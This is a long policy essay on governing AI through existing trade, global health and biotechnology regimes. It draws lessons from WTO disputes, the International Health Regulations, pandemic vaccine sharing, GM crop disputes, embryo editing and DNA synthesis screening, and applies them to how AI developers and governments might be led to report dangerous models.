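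Trade law is also poorly suited to anyone who wants more regulation. A WTO panel considers whether an existing rule discriminates or restricts trade too much, not whether a government should have adopted a rule it lacks. A country with no AI safety law is therefore in good standing, while one that tests foreign models has to defend doing so. In 2012 the United States lost a case over its ban on flavoured cigarettes because the ban covered clove cigarettes, mostly from Indonesia, but not menthol ones, mostly American. An AI rule with a threshold set just above the size of the leading domestic company's model would deserve to lose for the same reason. But a careful rule can survive a challenge, as Australia's plain packaging rule for cigarettes did after eight years.

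Governments can also claim a national security exemption from the ordinary rules. The main WTO treaty on goods lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another emergency in international relations. The United States has long held that each government judges this for itself. In 2019 a panel ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed, but it accepted Russia's defence of its restrictions on Ukrainian goods. In 2022 panels rejected the American security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs, and the United States appealed to an Appellate Body that had no members to hear the case. In December 2022 China complained about American controls on chip exports, the most important trade measure in AI. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security,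 and the complaint has not led to a ruling.

AI has both civilian and military uses, so almost any serious measure could qualify for the WTO's national security exception. An article in The Conversation argues that the major powers are therefore unlikely to let a global body police AI effectively, and cites the Appellate Body as an example of how their rivalry harms existing institutions. A dispute panel might still work for more routine questions, such as whether one country must accept another's test certificates. Companies have a lot of money at stake in these questions, which resemble disputes the WTO has handled well.

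### Trade bans as a penalty

States could also use trade restrictions to enforce AI rules made outside the WTO, without going through the WTO's courts. How lawful this is depends on what the restriction targets. LaForge and Orr propose that middle powers demand testing before release, which is a condition on the product. A country may impose such a condition if it treats its own developers the same way. Trager and colleagues would exclude goods because of how the exporting country regulates AI, which is harder to defend. Hoffman, Caleo and colleagues warn that such a ban could violate WTO agreements if its purpose is to change policy abroad rather than to protect consumers at home.

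A trade ban can survive a WTO dispute. In 1998 the Appellate Body rejected an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not make their boats use turtle-saving nets, because the United States had negotiated with only some exporters and had insisted on its own method. The United States then offered talks more widely and accepted other ways of protecting turtles, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001. That ban relied on an exception for conserving natural resources, so an AI ban would need to rely on the exceptions for health or security.

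The best precedent for enforcing a technology rule through trade is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members stopped trading in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and later banned imports of goods that contained them, such as fridges. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The trade bans probably helped, along with money for poorer countries and the arrival of affordable substitutes. The members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a solvent, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible because the finished board carries no trace. Customs officers would have the same trouble with goods made using an uncertified AI model.

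A penalty also has to be large compared with what the target gains by breaking the rule. About $1bn a year was enough to end a meat label that half the American meat industry already disliked. The EU kept its ban on hormones despite retaliation, because its consumers wanted the ban. A government that thinks AI will decide which country leads the world, as Lee suggests Washington and Beijing may, would put up with much higher tariffs than in either case.

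## Health rules: getting states to report outbreaks and share samples

Canadian ranchers could see that American slaughterhouses were buying fewer of their cattle, but an epidemic is harder to detect from abroad. Local doctors notice it first, and their government can withhold the news for a while. The government also controls the first samples of the virus, which scientists elsewhere need to make tests and vaccines. International health rules therefore depend on governments disclosing what they know even when doing so may hurt them. An agreement on AI would face a similar problem, because a model's developers will usually be the first to learn that it is dangerous.

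### From a first case to an emergency

Under the International Health Regulations, a government that detects a worrying event asks whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade because of it. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO. Under the amended text, which the Council of the EU has published, it must also report its response.

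Before declaring an emergency, the WHO's director-general consults the affected country's government and usually a committee of outside experts. Countries don't have to follow the advice issued with a declaration. According to Völkerrechtsblog's legal analysis *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), a country that goes further than the advice needs scientific grounds, must restrict travel no more than necessary, and must tell the WHO within 48 hours. A country that ignores these conditions faces no penalty.

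The current Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo went through this procedure quickly. The first known patient, a health worker, fell ill on 24 April, according to the WHO (2026). Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) reports that WHO officials heard of a suspected outbreak on 5 May and waited for test results before the public announcement on 15 May. The director-general declared an emergency on 17 May, the first time one had done so before convening the committee, which met two days later. In West Africa in 2014, the declaration came more than four months after the first notice of Ebola.

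By then, however, the virus had probably been spreading for about two months, according to Reuters' *Ebola likely circulating in Congo for 2 months* (2026). Congo does not seem to have hidden the outbreak, and a duty to report doesn't help when a government doesn't know it has one. *The Ebola outbreak started weeks ago, officials say* (Magome, 2026) describes how the authorities struggled to identify the Bundibugyo virus, a rarer cause of Ebola. The United States had also cancelled about 80 per cent of its aid agency's global health awards, according to Völkerrechtsblog. Thousands of community health workers lost their jobs as a result, some of whom might have raised the alarm.

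### Why a government might keep quiet

A government that knows about an outbreak has to weigh the consequences of reporting it. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that reporting brings help worth 1 and travel bans that do 5 units of damage. If the government conceals the outbreak, there is an even chance that the news gets out anyway, and the government then loses 6 in trade and reputation.

- Report: 1 − 5 = −4
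- Conceal: (½ × −6) + (½ × 0) = −3

The government does better by concealing the outbreak. It would report if the help were worth 3 instead of 1, since reporting would then yield −2. With help worth 1, it would report if the bans cost less than 4 or the chance of exposure were above two thirds.

The 2005 International Health Regulations made it harder for governments to hide outbreaks by allowing the WHO to act on unofficial reports, such as news stories and doctors' messages, and requiring governments to respond within 24 hours when the WHO asks about them.

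Help has been harder to increase. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds whose buyers would lose money if a large epidemic struck, so that the money could go to poor countries. Under their strict terms, the bonds paid nothing for Congo's Ebola epidemic of 2018–20, which killed more than 2,200 people, because almost all the deaths were in one country. They paid about $196m to 64 countries for COVID-19, but only after the virus had spread around the world.

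The bans are the largest loss in the example, and in 2026 countries imposed them immediately. WHO's declaration, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), advised every country to keep its borders open, because bans push people towards unmonitored crossings. A day later the United States restricted entry for non-citizens who had recently been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan (CDC, 2026), although WHO had reported no cases in South Sudan. By 26 May, Jordan, Bahrain, Canada and the Bahamas had announced bans too, according to the Sunday Times' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026), while the EU's health committee thought that even screening arrivals was unnecessary. KLM cancelled flights to Uganda because other countries' entry rules affected its crews, much as banks drop customers in countries on FATF's grey list.

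Uganda contained its own Ebola outbreak but still faced US travel measures. A senior health official declared the country free of Ebola on 6 October. Five days later the United States extended its measures for Congo, Uganda and South Sudan by another 30 days because, the CDC said, people were still crossing into Uganda from Congo (Sekyi, *US Extends Ebola Travel Notice for DRC, Uganda and South Sudan*, 2026). Congo's health minister had called the bans discriminatory in June, while admitting that his country's first response was inadequate (The Washington Times, 2026). By 24 November Congo had reported more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, and the WHO has kept the emergency in force (Xinhua, *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research*, 2026).

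Studies of past outbreaks mostly find that travel bans delay a disease without stopping it, so the WHO's declaration went too far in saying that such bans "have no basis in science". A delay is worth having if a country uses the time. New Zealand closed its borders in March 2020 and had no more deaths than usual over the next two years. But a ban that is sensible for the country imposing it still harms the country that reported the outbreak, which can discourage other governments from reporting theirs.

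### What happened in COVID-19

On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked for details the next day and received some on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had already sequenced the virus's genome, but it became public only on 11 January, when one team released it without official approval. On 20 January China confirmed that the virus was passing between people. On 22 and 23 January the WHO's emergency committee split over whether to advise declaring an international emergency. The WHO declared one on 30 January, and an independent panel later concluded that it could have done so on the 22nd.

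The WHO advised against travel restrictions then too. By 27 February, 38 countries had notified it of measures that significantly interfered with travel, and by late April every destination in the world had restrictions of some kind.

South Africa's experience in November 2021 fits the arithmetic above more closely. Its scientists reported the Omicron variant within days of finding it. Two days later, Britain, the EU and the United States had announced limits on travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at detecting variants. The complaint had merit, since Omicron was already in Europe.

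Preparedness scores were poor predictors of which countries would cope with COVID-19. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, ranked the United States first and Britain second out of 195 countries, and both went on to have high death rates for rich countries. A 2022 study in The Lancet compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infections or deaths, though people's trust in their government and in each other did matter. A 2023 study in BMJ Global Health adjusted for the age of each population and for uncounted deaths, and found that better-prepared countries did have fewer deaths. The scores probably measure something useful, but they cannot predict whether a government will use its laboratories and plans in an outbreak.

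States also score themselves on the capacities that the Regulations require. Wenham, Potluru and Massard da Fonseca (2024), in *Costing the intergovernmental negotiating body (INB) process*, report average compliance of 64 per cent in 2023. The figure mostly reflects capacities such as surveillance and staffing, and does not measure how many governments would report an outbreak that embarrassed them.

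### The amended rules, and the country that left

The 2024 amendments to the Regulations took effect on 19 September 2025. They add a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. The director-general decided that the Ebola epidemic did not meet its criteria. The amendments also create a way to coordinate funding for poorer countries and a committee of states to oversee the rules, which can assist states but not punish them. In the example, the amendments could make help more valuable if rich countries pay for it, but they do little to reduce the cost of bans.

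The United States rejected the amendments, and it left the WHO on 22 January 2026. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from a Canadian outlet hostile to the WHO's plans, reports both events and says that Canada accepted the amendments, which took effect there in May. The Regulations bind WHO members and non-members that opt in, so it is unclear whether even the older version still applies to the United States.

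The WHO also lost its largest financial contributor when the United States left. Völkerrechtsblog reports cuts to WHO programmes in Congo and Uganda, and a drop in contributions from Germany, now the largest donor. The United States has made its own arrangements, including a plan to quarantine exposed Americans at a military base in Kenya without Kenyan health officials. Kenya's High Court suspended the plan.

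### Virus samples for vaccines

A government can report an outbreak without sharing samples of the virus. Early in 2007 Indonesia, which then had the most deaths from H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending samples to the WHO's laboratories after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Indonesians might well have been unable to afford that vaccine. The WHO's members took four years to agree on a response, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011.

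Under the Framework, countries send a network of laboratories samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. A company that wants the samples signs a contract with the WHO. Vaccine makers choose two commitments from a list, such as giving the WHO at least 10 per cent of the vaccine they produce in a pandemic, or reserving at least 10 per cent for it at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also together pay $28m a year, half the network's estimated running cost in 2010.

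The WHO's contracts cover more than 400 million doses. If each person needs two, that is enough for 200 million people, or only about 2.4 per cent of the world's population. It would still vaccinate most health workers in poor countries, which would have to rely on donations without the Framework.

The Framework is not legally binding, but the contracts with companies are. A rich country's government therefore cannot simply drop the promise, although it could still block exports of the doses. The contracts are untested, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011. The contracts also have a gap, because a company no longer needs a physical sample to make a vaccine. In January 2020 Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of the genome's release, without having the virus.

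### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

No such contracts existed for COVID-19. Health organisations set up COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines and share them fairly, and 190 countries had joined by the end of 2020. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* (Ortiz-Millán, 2024) describes what followed. Rich countries bought doses for their own people first, and the companies supplied them first. During 2021 vaccine coverage reached about 75 per cent in high-income countries and 2 per cent in low-income ones. India, home of COVAX's main supplier, also stopped exports that spring to vaccinate its own people. COVAX closed at the end of 2023, and four months later only 32.7 per cent of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose.

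Ortiz-Millán concludes that a new agreement needs both penalties for governments and companies that break their commitments and rewards for those that keep them. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, relies instead on contracts like those for influenza. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it free. Companies made roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, and a fifth of that is about 2.2 billion, more than twice what COVAX delivered that year.

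States left the details to an annex on sharing viruses and benefits, and none can sign the WHO pandemic agreement until the annex is adopted. They missed the first deadline, in May 2026, and are now working towards May 2027. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November with "significant progress" but no final text, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more rounds will run from January to March.

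Most of the argument is about what a company must sign before it gets a virus or its genome. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need for Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly all the regional blocs called for contracts at the September round. African countries have proposed that each state or region keep control of its own samples and data, so a manufacturer would need one agreement with the country or a regional hub and another with the WHO (UA.News, *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*). This would give African governments the leverage that Indonesia had in 2007, but it could also slow research in the weeks when speed matters most. Negotiators have not yet agreed on which viruses the annex covers. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) notes a question in the September draft about whether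 to leave out influenza, which has its own framework.

Wenham and colleagues estimate that the first 15 negotiating sessions cost about $201m, mostly for officials' time. Flu companies take seven years to pay that much under the Framework. Wenham and colleagues suggest the talks may build trust between governments whatever happens to the treaty, but the estimate also gives an idea of how hard it is for a small health ministry to take part.

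### Reporting a dangerous model

The World Internet Conference takes the WHO's outbreak reporting as a model for early warning on AI. It proposes an international monitoring network, under the UN or a similar body, through which developers and governments would disclose safety incidents and the abilities of their newest models. The short list of alarm events that Gomez and colleagues drew up would help developers know what to report.

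According to the conference's report, AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD monitor that collects news stories, so they include only incidents covered in the press. A duty to report would be most useful for incidents the press has not covered.

A developer has more reason to stay quiet than a government with an outbreak. Sick people go to hospital and cross borders, whereas a model that can help somebody design a pathogen shows no outward sign while it sits on the company's own servers. If the chance of exposure in the earlier example falls from 50 per cent to 10, the expected loss from concealment is 0.6, while the loss from reporting is still 4. The company will keep quiet unless the help is worth more than 4.4 or the loss on exposure is more than 40. A law that California passed in 2025 requires large developers to report certain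 serious incidents within 15 days, but it caps the fine at $1m per violation, which is close to nothing for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Raising the chance of exposure may be easier than raising the fine. In large cases, the SEC pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty. If a similar reward for laboratory staff brought the chance of exposure back to 50 per cent, any loss above 8 would be enough.

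Leniency is probably the easiest reward to offer for reporting. American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA programme within ten days normally escape a fine or suspension, and the aviation authorities learn of near misses that would otherwise go unreported. AI developers could get confidentiality and the same kind of protection. This would not make up for a laboratory's biggest loss, the months of delay while its rivals carry on. To reduce that loss, a regulator could make every company with a comparable model run the same test as soon as one of them reports a problem. The American body that Hassabis proposed could require this in the United States, but nobody could require it in both the United States and China.

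Governments would be harder to persuade to report. No government wants an Ebola outbreak to continue, but it may want to keep a model that can break into another country's power grid, because the model is also a weapon, and reporting it would reveal a military secret. Governments might agree to report only events that also threaten the country where they happen, such as criminals stealing a model or a model running outside its developer's control. Nuclear power provides a precedent. The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident in 1986 only after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation, and within five months states had agreed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. That convention is easier to uphold than one on models would be, because neighbouring countries can detect fallout but could not detect the theft of a model, at least until somebody used it.

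An international body could also declare an AI emergency, which might help even if the declaration weren't binding. During COVID-19, governments cited the WHO's declaration in their decrees, and courts considered it when judging whether restrictions were lawful, according to Völkerrechtsblog. An official who wanted to block a dangerous model could use an expert declaration in the same way. The declaration would have to come much faster than in health, because malicious software can spread around the world in hours. Somebody would therefore need the power to declare first and consult afterwards, as the WHO's director-general did in May. The accompanying advice would matter just as much. For Ebola, the WHO recommends isolating patients and restricting their contacts' movements while leaving borders open. The equivalent for AI is to restrict the faulty model but not the company's other products,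 which would also make the next company less afraid to report.

### Access to AI as the reward

Most countries have no frontier laboratory to report on, but they have data, markets and knowledge of attacks on their own networks, and many want better access to AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) looks at two health bodies as models for providing that access. Gavi, founded in 2000, negotiates vaccine prices with manufacturers and shares the cost with poor countries, whose health ministries run the programmes. The Global Fund, founded in 2002, pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria based on plans that countries submit. An AI fund like these could pay for computing power, training or licences, and let each government choose among them.

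Gavi says it has helped to vaccinate more than a billion children. Even allowing for those whom governments would have vaccinated anyway, it is one of the more successful international bodies. But it depends on donors. In 2025 it raised a little over $9bn of the $11.9bn it wanted for the next five years, and the Global Fund fell much further short of its target. A government that accepted AI rules in return for access would also depend on other countries' budgets.

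Unlike vaccines, AI can be misused, so the Carnegie Endowment expects donors to attach conditions to sharing it. The stricter model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries get help with civilian nuclear power if they agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. This worked partly because countries could not get the technology elsewhere without similar conditions. China may offer its AI with fewer conditions than Western donors do, and anyone can download open models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek for free. Strict rules on access to American models could lead countries to use Chinese ones instead.

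Countries could also ask for payment for what they supply. The Carnegie Endowment suggests an arrangement for AI training data similar to the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement in force since 2014 under which users of a country's plants, animals and microbes must get its consent and share the benefits. But companies signed the flu Framework's contracts because they needed the samples. A developer that can collect a country's text and pictures from the internet has little need to sign, like a vaccine maker that already has the genome.

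Defensive help looks like the most promising reward for reporting. A country that reported an AI-assisted attack on its hospitals could get free use of the best models to find and repair flaws in the hospitals' software. Free models for general use would give it no such reason to report, since it could get those from China. The developer would learn how criminals were misusing its product and could warn other customers before the same attack reached them.

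## Biotechnology under trade, health and biodiversity rules

Genetically modified crops carry genes that scientists inserted in the laboratory, such as a bacterial gene that makes maize poisonous to certain caterpillars. Farmers began planting these crops on a large scale in 1996, and by 2003 international trade, health and environmental regimes all covered them. No other technology has been under all three kinds of rules for so long, so these crops are the best test so far of governing a technology through bodies set up for other purposes.

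### Three regimes and one sack of seed

Under the WTO's food and health agreement, a government that has doubts about an American company's plan to sell that maize in its country needs a risk assessment to refuse it. If there is too little scientific evidence for an assessment, the government may refuse the maize provisionally. *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* (Oliva and Zarrilli, 2007) sets out four conditions for doing so: the evidence must be insufficient, the refusal must rest on what is known, and the government must look for better evidence and review its decision within a reasonable time.

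Codex, the food-standards commission, adopted a guideline in 2003 for assessing food from modified plants such as this maize. Assessors compare the modified plant with an ordinary one that people have long eaten, and then study the differences. They check whether the new protein is toxic or resembles a known allergen, and whether the nutrients have changed. This comparison is more practical than the high-dose animal tests used for food additives, because a rat can't eat a hundred times its normal diet in maize.

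The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which states adopted in 2000 under the UN's biodiversity convention, covers living modified organisms that cross borders. An exporter of modified seed for planting must notify the importing country and wait for its consent before the first shipment. Modified grain for food or animal feed goes through a lighter procedure, in which governments post their decisions on a shared website. A country may refuse an import despite "lack of scientific certainty" about possible harm. It can also make the exporter pay for the risk assessment.

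The Protocol therefore lets a government that is unsure about the maize refuse it for as long as the uncertainty lasts, whereas under the WTO agreement the government is expected to try to resolve it. The negotiators knew that the two could conflict. They wrote in the Protocol's preamble that it did not change countries' rights under other treaties, but also that it was not subordinate to those treaties.

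### Europe's moratorium

From October 1998, the European Union approved almost no genetically modified crops. A group of member governments said they would block approvals until the EU adopted stricter rules on labelling the crops and tracing them through the food chain.

American maize growers lost most of their European market during the ban. In the three years before it, the United States sold the EU about $300m of maize a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010), and during the ban it sold less than a tenth of that. The EU had already approved one American variety, but American farmers also grew others, and grain merchants mixed them. If a merchant buys from 100 farms and one has planted an unapproved variety, the whole load cannot be sold in Europe.

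In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina brought WTO complaints against the EU, then known there as the European Communities. They challenged the general moratorium, the delays to particular products, and bans by six member countries on crops that the EU had approved. The EU replied that there was no moratorium, since no law or formal decision had imposed one.

The WTO panel took more than three years to produce its 1,087-page report, *European Communities* (2006). It found that a moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused "undue delay". According to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the US Trade Representative's record of the case, the panel also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products the complainants named. The six countries lost too, because no risk assessment supported their bans.

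The panel judged a delay more by its reason than by its length. One modified potato had waited more than seven years, and the panel still did not find the delay undue. The EU had two possible justifications for its general moratorium. The first was that its existing law was inadequate, but the panel answered that the EU could have approved crops with extra conditions. The second was that the science was still developing. The panel accepted that a government could take the time it reasonably needed, but thought that caution without limits would "swallow the discipline", making the rule against delay pointless.

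The national bans raised a harder problem because the EU's scientific committees had assessed the banned crops and found them acceptable. The panel reasoned that if scientists had been able to do an adequate assessment, the evidence could not be insufficient, so Austria and the others could not use the provisional clause. Oliva and Zarrilli, writing for the UN's trade and development body, pointed out that once one country had assessed a product, every other country might lose the right to call the evidence inadequate. In 2008, in a later round of the hormones dispute, the Appellate Body took a looser view and accepted that new findings can cast doubt on evidence that once looked sufficient. A country that distrusted an American safety certificate for an AI product would have to rely on that looser view.

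The panel declined to rule on whether modified food was safe, although people on both sides had hoped it would. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *From 800 pages to 1* (2006) lists what the panel said it had not examined: whether the products were safe, whether they were "like" ordinary ones, whether the EU could demand approval before sale, whether it could assess products one by one, and whether its scientists had reached the right conclusions. The EU could therefore keep its whole approval system as long as it avoided unjustified delays.

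### Why the Protocol did not count

The EU had asked the panel to read the WTO agreement in light of the Cartagena Protocol. Under the general law of treaties, a court interpreting one treaty must take account of other rules that apply "in the relations between the parties", so whether the panel had to consider the Protocol depended on who "the parties" were.

The panel decided that "the parties", whose shared rules it had to take into account when interpreting WTO agreements, were all the members of the WTO. It was therefore not obliged to consider the Cartagena Protocol, which the United States had not signed and Argentina and Canada had signed but not ratified. The Protocol had also entered into force 13 days after the WTO set up the panel. The panel reasoned that a state was unlikely to agree to let rules it had rejected change the meaning of a treaty it had accepted. It could still have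 used the Protocol much as it used a dictionary, to clarify what words meant, but it did not find this necessary.

The panel's argument about consent is reasonable, but on its reading a WTO panel would almost never have to take account of another treaty, because hardly any treaty includes every WTO member. Even the Protocol, which had 135 ratifications when Oliva and Zarrilli wrote, did not meet the test. Several African countries had based strict import rules on the Protocol, and Oliva and Zarrilli warned that the Protocol might give them little protection in a dispute.

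An AI treaty could run into the same obstacle. Suppose 130 countries agreed that any of them could refuse an AI product until someone had tested it, and the United States stayed out. If the United States complained at the WTO about a refusal, a panel that followed the 2006 report could judge the refusal by trade rules alone. Other panels are not bound to follow that report, and the Appellate Body never heard the case, so the question is still open. But the treaty's drafters would be wise to settle its relationship with trade law in advance, which the Protocol's negotiators did not do.

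### What Europe changed

The EU had restarted approvals in May 2004, before the ruling, once its new labelling rules were in place. Those rules require a label on food and feed if more than 0.9 per cent of an ingredient comes from approved modified crops, which is 540 tonnes in a 60,000-tonne cargo. At the time, the limit for varieties the EU had not approved was zero.

The WTO ruling against the EU had limited effect. The EU did not appeal, but in December 2006, a month after the WTO adopted the report, only four of the 25 member governments supported the European Commission's attempt to make Austria lift its bans on two kinds of maize. Austria later allowed imports. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in January 2008, then agreed with the EU to suspend the request. The American trade office still lists the case as pending. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, mainly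 in return for meetings with the Commission twice a year.

Between 1998 and 2010 the EU approved only two genetically modified crops for planting, an insect-resistant maize grown mostly in Spain and a starch potato that its maker withdrew in 2012. In 2015 the EU let each government ban planting for reasons unrelated to safety, such as land use, and 19 countries asked to exclude all or part of their territory. The EU largely ended its internal dispute by giving up on a common rule for planting.

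In June 2026 the EU adopted separate rules for plants made with newer techniques such as CRISPR, which can alter a plant's own genes without adding genes from another species. The law will treat these plants much like conventional ones if breeders could have produced the same changes by conventional means, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels, bans in organic production*, though seed bags must still carry a label. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the old rules, and governments can still ban farmers from growing them. Most of the law applies from 17 July 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026).

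This brings Europe closer to the American principle of judging a plant by its characteristics, not by how it was made. But plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot use the easier route, and most of the crops in the WTO dispute had one or both of those traits. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) points out that the EU still has no equivalent route for gene-edited farm animals or microbes.

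### Whether the overlap made the conflict worse

Mark Pollack, a political scientist, and Gregory Shaffer, a law professor, argued in *When Cooperation Fails* (2009) that overlapping international rules made it easier for the United States and the EU not to compromise over genetically modified foods, because each could cite a different set. Each side took the issue to the body that seemed most likely to favour its own approach, so that other countries would bear the cost of adapting. The United States preferred the WTO, and the EU preferred the biodiversity talks. Pollack and Shaffer summarise the argument in *The Interaction of International and Domestic Law* (Opinio Juris, 2010).

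Pollack and Shaffer also think that the overlap damaged the regimes. Governments once had little reason to fight over Codex standards, but after the WTO agreement of 1995, a country that lost an argument among food scientists could later lose a trade dispute. That same year, Codex approved limits for growth hormones in beef by only 33 votes to 29, an unusually bitter result for a technical body. They call this the "hardening" of soft law. The WTO's rules became softer, as the panel, faced with rival treaties and powerful states on both sides, ruled on procedure and did not settle the main disagreement.

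The argument is persuasive about Codex but less so about the conflict as a whole, because the EU also kept its ban on hormones in beef after losing at the WTO, and no biodiversity treaty covered that dispute. European voters disliked both hormone-treated beef and genetically modified food, and the food scandals of the 1990s, above all mad cow disease, had left them with little trust in official assurances. Pollack and Shaffer themselves give those scandals an important role. A single regime would probably not have persuaded these voters.

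Trade also continued. The EU still imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mostly genetically modified, to feed its livestock. Worldwide, farmers planted 102 million hectares of modified crops in 2006 and 134 million in 2009, and the area has since passed 200 million. *Who Decides and Why?*, Rebecca Bratspies's 2010 review of the book in Opinio Juris, credits international institutions with channelling the dispute and preventing a trade war. Pollack and Shaffer largely agree, finding that the 2006 ruling strengthened the Commission against reluctant member governments and that the two sides learned to manage a dispute they could not settle.

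Some of the burden fell on farmers outside Europe. American growers became wary of new varieties that the EU might reject. In 2002, during a food shortage, Zambia turned away American maize that might be genetically modified because it feared for both its people's health and its exports to Europe.

The Codex guideline is the best evidence of real cooperation. American and European assessors now make the same basic comparison between a modified plant and an ordinary one, and often reach the same conclusion. But European governments regularly fail to form a majority for or against the crop, so the Commission approves it by default. Codex members debated labelling, and what consumers should be told, for about two decades. In 2011 they settled for a list of existing Codex texts and an acknowledgement that countries take different approaches.

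### Editing human embryos

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Such changes can pass to the person's children, so scientists call the practice heritable genome editing. None of the three regimes that cover modified maize suits it. In this case nothing crossed a border and nobody caught a disease, and the Protocol's definition of living modified organisms was never meant for people.

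The WHO set up an expert committee the following month. In 2019 the committee advised that it would be irresponsible for anyone to proceed with clinical uses of heritable editing, and the WHO opened a registry of trials involving human gene editing. In 2021 the committee published a governance framework, which describes what health ministries, research funders, ethics committees, journals and patent offices could each do. The framework also works through invented cases, such as a clinic that sells unproven treatments, and recommends a way for people to report suspected abuses.

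The WHO framework is soft law, and the WHO has no inspectors to enforce it. Its registry depends on researchers to enter their own trials. He Jiankui entered his in a Chinese registry only in the month he announced it, long after the pregnancy had begun. A registry is useful for the hundreds of ordinary gene-therapy trials, where researchers have every reason to be open, and journals and funders can easily require registration. It is much less likely to catch another researcher like He.

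National law has done more. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China then made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Since 2015 the US Congress has added a clause to annual budget laws that prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of the procedure. In a survey published in 2020, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none that expressly permitted it. By the end of 2025 no other team had publicly reported a birth. It is unclear how much the rules contributed to this, since editing embryos is still unreliable and most parents at risk of passing on a disease can screen their embryos instead.

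Embryo editing may soon put these rules to a harder test. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money to study it, and the Wall Street Journal reported that one of them, Preventive, had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates. That would be a simple form of regulatory arbitrage, since a couple can fly to a clinic in any country that allows the procedure. The same year, three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium. The WHO is the obvious body to lead one, but the United States, home to the best-known start-ups, left the organisation in January 2026.

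### DNA made to order

Laboratories can now email a genetic sequence to a company and receive the DNA in the post. Researchers use this DNA to make vaccines, insulin and other products, but someone could also try to order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a Guardian journalist had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address, and in 2024 researchers at MIT showed that sellers would still supply fragments of the 1918 flu virus.

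The main safeguard is screening, in which the seller compares each order with a list of dangerous organisms and, if something matches, checks who the customer is and why they want it. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, found that no country yet legally required sellers to do this. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has a voluntary standard, but many sellers are not members.

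Berman's main argument is that states need no new treaty to require screening of DNA orders. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has 188 members, requires states to take any measures needed to prevent people from making biological weapons, and its ban covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production". UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, requires controls on the materials used to make these weapons. The International Health Regulations require countries to build the capacity to prevent outbreaks, natural or not. Berman concludes that these duties already extend to screening DNA orders, and that the convention's members need only say so at one of their meetings.

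Berman's reading of the texts is good, and a shared statement would be much quicker to agree on than a treaty. But most governments have acted as if they did not have the duty Berman describes. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and talks on adding them collapsed in 2001, so no one can make a government accept Berman's reading. By Berman's count, more than 100 countries had no biosecurity framework in 2021, and only the United States and Britain had issued screening guidance.

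DNA sellers also have a commercial reason to delay screening. If screening cost a hypothetical $2 an order, it would equal 2 per cent of the price of a $100 order, but 10 per cent if the price fell to $20. A rival abroad that skipped screening could charge less. California's governor vetoed a state law on screening partly because a patchwork of rules seemed a poor answer to an international problem.

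Governments have had more success setting conditions on the research they fund. Since April 2025, researchers with American federal funding have had to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders, and these researchers account for an estimated three-quarters of American demand. An executive order in May 2025 called for a stronger version of this requirement by August, but none had appeared when Berman's article went to press in April 2026. Outside tests suggest that some American suppliers do not follow the guidance.

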